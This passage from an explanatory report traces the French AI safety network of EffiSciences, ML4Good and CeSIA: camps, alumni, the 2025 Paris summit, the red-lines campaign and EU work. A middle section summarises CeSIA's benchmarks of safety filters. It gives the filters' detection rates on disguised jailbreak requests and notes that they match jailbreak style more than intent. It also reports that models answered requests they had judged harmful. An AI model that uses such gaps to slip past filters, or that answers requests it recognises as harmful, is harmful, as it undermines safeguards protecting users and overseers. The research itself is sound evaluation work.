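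The camps' intended participants have also changed. The first camps took students with a little programming experience. In its call for the next European camps, ML4Good (2026) sought people who had already taken a first step, such as an introductory course, and wanted to move on to a fellowship, a job or an ambitious project. Oliveira said ML4Good was recruiting more professionals because its board expected advanced AI to arrive sooner than it previously had and wanted people who could contribute at once, and because employers had roles that recent graduates could not easily fill.

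This approach partly avoids the shortage of internships that had held back EffiSciences' students, because experienced lawyers and engineers don't need internships. It helps less with people who still need support after a camp. Oliveira said there was little follow-up beyond occasional meetings at conferences and updates by message. EffiSciences' study groups had failed for lack of support, and ML4Good seems to have responded by choosing participants who need less support.

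Three of the four European camps that ML4Good announced for September and October 2026 were in France, one technical and two on governance. The fourth was a technical camp in the UK. ML4Good had also announced six camps for the spring, which brought the year's total to ten, the number CeSIA had planned in 2024. It expected to add another in East Asia. All the camps are in English and the European ones accept applicants from across the continent, so the camps in France are no longer designed mainly for French participants.

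### What still connects the three organisations

Segerie is the strongest link between CeSIA and ML4Good. He directs CeSIA, and in early 2026 he still listed himself as ML4Good's founder and curriculum designer. In a 2025 job advertisement, ML4Good told applicants that they did not need deep knowledge of AI safety because Segerie supervised the curriculum. The organisations also share teachers. Diego Dorn, the main contributor to CeSIA's first research project, was head teacher at several camps.

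The camps use CeSIA's textbook, and CeSIA lists the first governance camp and the first camps in Asia and Canada among its completed courses. Some ML4Good alumni have gone on to work at CeSIA. Oliveira mentioned a board at ML4Good but did not name its members, so it is unclear whether the two organisations also share directors. CeSIA's board at launch included Jonathan Claybrough of the European Network for AI Safety, Alix Pham of the Simon Institute and Milo Rignell of the AI company LightOn.

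Both organisations can claim the same results because they have so much in common. CeSIA said in its launch announcement, "We created ML4Good", although the first camp took place two years before CeSIA existed. The claim is understandable because the people were largely the same, but anyone adding up the two organisations' alumni or students would count many of them twice.

EffiSciences has the weakest remaining ties to the other two organisations. ML4Good acknowledges that its camps began there, and Siméon Campos, a co-founder of EffiSciences, advised CeSIA at its launch. EffiSciences lost its director and the head of its AI unit in the split, and its remaining work was close to its original purpose. In early 2025 Andréoletti was still working on the report on recherche impliquée and helping to organise a second session of the seminar, and EffiSciences also ran the biorisk course at ENS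 Ulm. It is unclear how active the association has been since then.

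## Alumni in French research and policy, and the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

ML4Good and Segerie have each listed places where camp alumni went on to work. In its call for the autumn 2026 camps, ML4Good named the UK AI Safety Institute, the European Commission, MATS, CeSIA, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. In his CV, Segerie listed the EU AI Office, the Commission office that supervises general-purpose AI. He also named MATS, Mistral AI, the GPAI Policy Lab, Seldon Lab and LawZero, a research non-profit led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

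The two lists cover ten organisations, counting the AI Office as part of the Commission. Four are French: CeSIA, SaferAI, the GPAI Policy Lab and Mistral. People from the circle around the camps founded the first three. Segerie co-founded CeSIA, Siméon Campos of EffiSciences founded SaferAI, and Tom David, who helped launch the organisation behind ML4Good, co-founded the GPAI Policy Lab. The founders have created some of the jobs that EffiSciences' students lacked in 2023. That is an achievement, but it is weak evidence that established French employers want people with this training. Mistral is the only established French employer on the lists, and neither list includes a French public body.

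Neither ML4Good nor Segerie gives names, numbers or job titles, though Segerie writes that "hundreds of professionals" have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good. Twenty or so camps of 20 people make about 400 alumni, so at least half would have had to change career for this to be true, unless he is also counting students from CeSIA's courses. In 2023, EffiSciences found that 44 per cent of alumni were "highly involved", which is a much looser test than changing career.

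### Alumni, teachers and founders

The best-known people in this network joined it by routes other than attending the camps, as far as their published biographies show. CeSIA mentions Diego Dorn as a teacher at the camps, not as a participant, although he was also at EPFL, where the Lausanne group is based. Campos co-founded EffiSciences before the first camp. Alexandre Variengien, who led CeSIA's first benchmark project according to the OECD's *Alexandre Variengien*, came from interpretability research.

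David came from French public institutions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Tom David* lists a degree from ENS de Lyon, work at the gendarmerie's research centre and in a prefect's office, and a post at Institut Montaigne, an influential Paris think tank. He also co-founded PRISM Eval, which tests AI models for safety, and sits on the EU's scientific panel on AI. In a funding request, *Hiring AI policy collaborators to prepare France AI Action Summit*, David mentions helping to launch the organisation that ran the ML4Good camps, which makes him an organiser.

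Charles Martinet, CeSIA's head of policy, studied at Sciences Po and then held fellowships at the French economy ministry, the European Parliament and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The OECD's *Charles Martinet* doesn't mention an ML4Good camp, although a short biography could easily leave out a ten-day camp. ML4Good says some of its alumni work at CeSIA and SaferAI. They may well have contributed to both organisations' research and policy work, but their names are not public, so their contributions can't be identified.

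### Testing the filters around language models

CeSIA's main technical project concerns filters, which are separate programs that companies often run alongside the language models they offer to flag harmful content in users' requests, the model's replies or both. Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *BELLS* that researchers had many ways of testing models but no recognised way of testing these filters.

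Dorn and colleagues proposed tests for known failures, for newly discovered ones, and for AI agents, which act over many steps. Independent testers could keep some of the tests for new failures private so that developers could not prepare for them. The 2024 paper contained only one worked example, on agents. A language model played text adventure games 200 times, half under instructions to act ethically and half under instructions to act as unethically as it could. They hid the instructions and built a simple detector to guess which kind the model had received. After 80 steps, the detector scored 0.97 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure. Agents are still hard to monitor because one may make a promise at step 3 and break it at step 30, which a filter that reads one step at a time will miss.

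In the project's best-known early result, from later in 2024, CeSIA reported that every filter it tested detected less than 34.2 per cent of the jailbreaks in at least one set. Jailbreaks are requests worded to get past a model's safety rules. A filter can fail on one set and still be useful, but its worst result matters more than its average because attackers choose their own methods.

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) reports a much larger test. The researchers collected 990 harmless, borderline and harmful requests, with the harmful ones spread across 11 categories, and produced more than 5,000 disguised versions. They then compared five specialised filters with six general-purpose models, which they simply asked whether each request was harmful. The table shows all five filters and three of the general-purpose models.

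| System | Type | Direct harmful requests caught | Disguised harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Overall score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.89 |
| Mistral Large | General | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.83 |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.82 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.81 |
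| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.70 |
| LangKit | Specialised | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.67 |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.65 |

(The paper's main results table appears to have the headings for direct and disguised requests the wrong way round. Its separate rates for each category of harm roughly average out to the figures shown here as direct.)

LLM Guard caught four in five disguised requests and almost none of the plain ones. Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that such filters detect the style of familiar jailbreaks rather than what the user is asking for. They called this a "bitter lesson", after the idea in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones.

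The comparison is a little unfair to some of the filters. Meta built Prompt Guard to spot attacks, so its low score on plainly worded requests is expected. NeMo, the best of the specialised filters, is a general model (GPT-3.5) with an elaborate prompt, and its score is too close to Mistral Large's to show which is better. Still, a company that relied only on one of the weaker filters would miss most openly harmful requests.

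The general models also often answered requests that they had correctly classed as harmful when asked to judge them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30 per cent of these requests, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Mariaccia and colleagues suggested having a model check each request before it replies.

Within a year, part of the bitter lesson no longer held. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers and added speed and cost to the comparison. The best specialised filters now matched the best general models on plainly harmful content, at 93 to 96 per cent, and specialised filters typically ran about five times faster. General models still had higher median detection of jailbreaks on three of four datasets, but the most advanced commercial ones cost ten to a hundred times more to run. Both kinds of system had changed since 2025, so the earlier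 result may have been right at the time. CeSIA deserves credit because Mariaccia, one of its own researchers, helped to publish a result that weakened its most striking finding.

### French AI policy before the summit

The French government was more worried about falling behind in AI than about losing control of it. In September 2023 Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up a committee on generative AI under the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of ENS. Its members included Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Yann LeCun of Meta, both sceptical of catastrophic risks. In its March 2024 report, the committee made 25 recommendations, mostly on training, research and computing power. It compared fears about AI to earlier fears of electricity and trains, and strongly supported open-source models. It also wanted France to lead on international AI governance and called for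 a world AI organisation.

Bouverot then became the lead organiser of the next international summit. The first, at Bletchley Park in 2023, had been an "AI Safety Summit". France called its own an "AI Action Summit" and made safety one of five themes, alongside work, the public interest, the AI industry and global governance. The government also addressed the technical side of safety. In May 2024 it announced a national centre for evaluating AI, to be run by the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory, LNE.

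### CeSIA's part in the summit

CeSIA's claim to have influenced the summit rests partly on a consultation that preceded it. The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, led the expert part. Its *Citizens and Experts Unite* describes input from more than 200 experts and 10,000 citizens. CeSIA reported that the final report to the organisers cited its contribution 11 times, but The Future Society's public summary doesn't name individual contributors, so it can't be used to check that figure. Some recommendations, such as clear thresholds for oversight and a report card on companies' commitments, fit CeSIA's aims, while others concerned energy use, education and health care. Even if the count is right, it measures CeSIA's influence on the consultation, not on the governments that received the results.

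CeSIA also co-organised a symposium with talks by Bengio; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and author of a standard AI textbook; and Dan Nechita, who had worked on the AI Act at the European Parliament. The panel unanimously favoured "red lines" for AI. Segerie lists the symposium among his work for the February 2025 summit, but CeSIA had already described it in its launch announcement in late 2024. CeSIA also held a series of round tables, the Turing Dialogues, which it described as an official side event of the summit. They attracted Mistral, Mozilla, the OECD, LNE, the French data protection authority (CNIL) and the national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI). Segerie also mentions an official side event with the UN, the Centre for the Governance of AI and METR, which tests advanced models, but it isn't clear whether this was part of the same series.

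This was remarkable access for an organisation less than a year old. The round tables brought together people worried about catastrophic risks, French regulators, and Mistral, which did not share those worries.

CeSIA also tried to reach the public by advising nine French YouTubers or giving them interviews. One of the resulting videos passed three million views in a month. CeSIA concluded that nearly a tenth of French YouTube users had seen it, which assumes that every view came from a different person in France.

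David worked on the same questions separately. He had attended the Seoul summit of May 2024. He asked donors to pay two assistants for six months so he could answer more requests from decision-makers. CeSIA, Segerie and David do not identify any of the people who worked on the summit as former camp participants.

### Who can take credit for INESIA?

The government announced its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025. INESIA has no legal status of its own and coordinates ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN (a state office of digital experts) under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry. The UK, by contrast, had built an institute with its own large technical staff.

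Both CeSIA and David claim some part in this. CeSIA wrote in late 2024 that it was advising the government on the new body and had close links with LNE. David contributed to an Institut Montaigne paper proposing a French AI authority, which he says led to the institute's creation. The government had announced the evaluation centre in May 2024, when CeSIA was about two months old, so CeSIA can't have originated the idea. It could have influenced the design, but hasn't said what it recommended. The paper may have mattered more, because Institut Montaigne already had the government's attention, but David's is the only account of its effect.

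### What governments agreed in Paris

According to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025), sixty countries signed a declaration that AI should be open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. In the official statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada also published, participants gave priority to the public interest and to narrowing digital divides between countries, and set no red lines. France announced about $112 billion of investment in AI at the summit.

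Campos and Chloé Touzet, also of SaferAI, sharply criticised the summit in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. At Seoul, companies had promised to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but the French organisers left any follow-up out of the programme. They also sidelined the International AI Safety Report, in which about 100 scientists had summarised the evidence on AI risks. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* counts the report's publication among the main outcomes, but publication doesn't show that ministers discussed it.

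The French government changed the agenda partly because President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI rather than focus on risk management, and to make the technology accessible to poorer countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. He also hoped to offer an alternative to American and Chinese leadership. The earlier summits had involved far fewer countries. Governments with no advanced AI companies had little to gain from a meeting about the safety policies of a handful of firms, but jobs, culture and energy use gave them a reason to attend.

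That explains why France added subjects, but not why it dropped the follow-up to Seoul, which would have taken little time in a programme of several days. Campos and Touzet repeated a proposal from Oxford researchers that future summits have two tracks, one for the most advanced systems and one for wider public benefits, and France could have organised the Paris summit this way.

CeSIA had hoped to stop France from weakening international coordination on AI risks. In a May 2026 newsletter, *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, it judged that the summit had produced no significant progress on such coordination. CeSIA's work in Paris brought it contacts and visibility but had no identifiable effect on what governments agreed.

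### Red lines

CeSIA brought its main idea from the symposium to the United Nations. In September 2025, CeSIA, The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026. Twelve Nobel laureates and ten former heads of state signed it. Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa presented the call at the UN General Assembly, and Bengio mentioned it at the Security Council.

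The individual signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines include people from the same French network, such as Campos and ML4Good's director, Nia Gardner. The initial signatories also include the founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai and the heads of several American safety organisations, so the call had support well beyond CeSIA's circle.

Signatures were easier to get than government action. In its later funding appeal, CeSIA planned to find a government willing to champion the idea, win a G7 statement in June 2026 and secure a UN General Assembly resolution in September. It thought France was ideal for the role because it held the G7 presidency that year and is a permanent member of the Security Council. The proposed G7 statement would commit governments to building the capacity for a coordinated slowdown, but not yet to slowing anything down.

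CeSIA also wanted AI companies to agree on when a model becomes too dangerous. For example, it put OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at a fivefold acceleration and Anthropic's at a twofold one. In March 2026 it co-organised a workshop in London where staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies compared their thresholds. In February, at the AI summit in Delhi, it had brought together officials from the EU, Japan, Singapore, Brazil, Denmark, Canada and UNESCO to discuss red lines. Segerie's list of participants does not include France.

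Funding was uncertain at the start of this campaign. Nine days before the appeal closed, donors on Manifund had pledged nothing, although Longview Philanthropy had recommended CeSIA for $2 million over two years. By July 2026 CeSIA was still doing groundwork. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* describes its work on the list of prohibited practices in a model treaty from the Future of Life Institute. The list includes autonomous cyberweapons and help with weapons of mass destruction. CeSIA had also analysed 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI governance and found that 73 per cent mentioned safety. People who write to such a consultation are more likely than most people to want governance, so the figure is weak evidence of opinion elsewhere.

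### Work for the EU

CeSIA has had more concrete results in Brussels. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. CeSIA contributed to all three rounds of drafting, and Segerie writes that the final draft includes some of CeSIA's recommendations word for word, though he doesn't say which ones. Martinet also took part in the drafting, as an independent expert, before he joined CeSIA. Waibl and colleagues later matched BELLS-O's categories of harm to the Code's, so that companies could use the benchmark to check whether their filters cover the risks listed in the Code.

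From 2026 to 2028 CeSIA is also part of a group that evaluates harmful manipulation for the EU AI Office. CeSIA is responsible for modelling how the harm could happen. Its partners are Transluce, EquiStamp and Apart Research, whose hackathons EffiSciences had hosted in its first year. This contract is better evidence of CeSIA's standing than the citations or the side events, because a public authority chose the group to do technical work.

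It also puts CeSIA in an awkward position. On 9 July 2026 CeSIA wrote to the president of the Commission, together with six other European organisations, Bengio, Russell and Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament who had steered the AI Act. They urged the Commission to use the powers it would gain on 2 August, which include ordering evaluations of models and fining companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue. CeSIA was campaigning for strict enforcement while working for the office that enforces the rules. The two roles are compatible if CeSIA is open about both, but a company that receives a critical evaluation could use the letter to question CeSIA's neutrality.

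### French opinion and French policy in 2026

CeSIA commissioned a poll from OpinionWay to show that the French public wanted more caution than its government did. Only 8 per cent of respondents wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42 per cent wanted to slow it sharply or pause it, and half chose neither. Asked what should guide AI above all, 62 per cent chose safety, rights and ethics, and 21 per cent chose performance and innovation. Three quarters feared losing control of some AI systems. The survey didn't mention jobs or investment, so respondents could choose safety without weighing it against either.

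The French government has since made an international consensus on AI safety one of the digital priorities of its G7 presidency, which is closer to the language of the Bletchley summit than to that of the Paris summit. But it also backed the EU's "Digital Omnibus", which delays the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by nearly two years. Segerie has spoken twice at the French Senate, once in front of the minister for AI, so French policymakers are listening to CeSIA. France has not yet become the champion of red lines that CeSIA wanted, and its G7 presidency ends on 31 December 2026.
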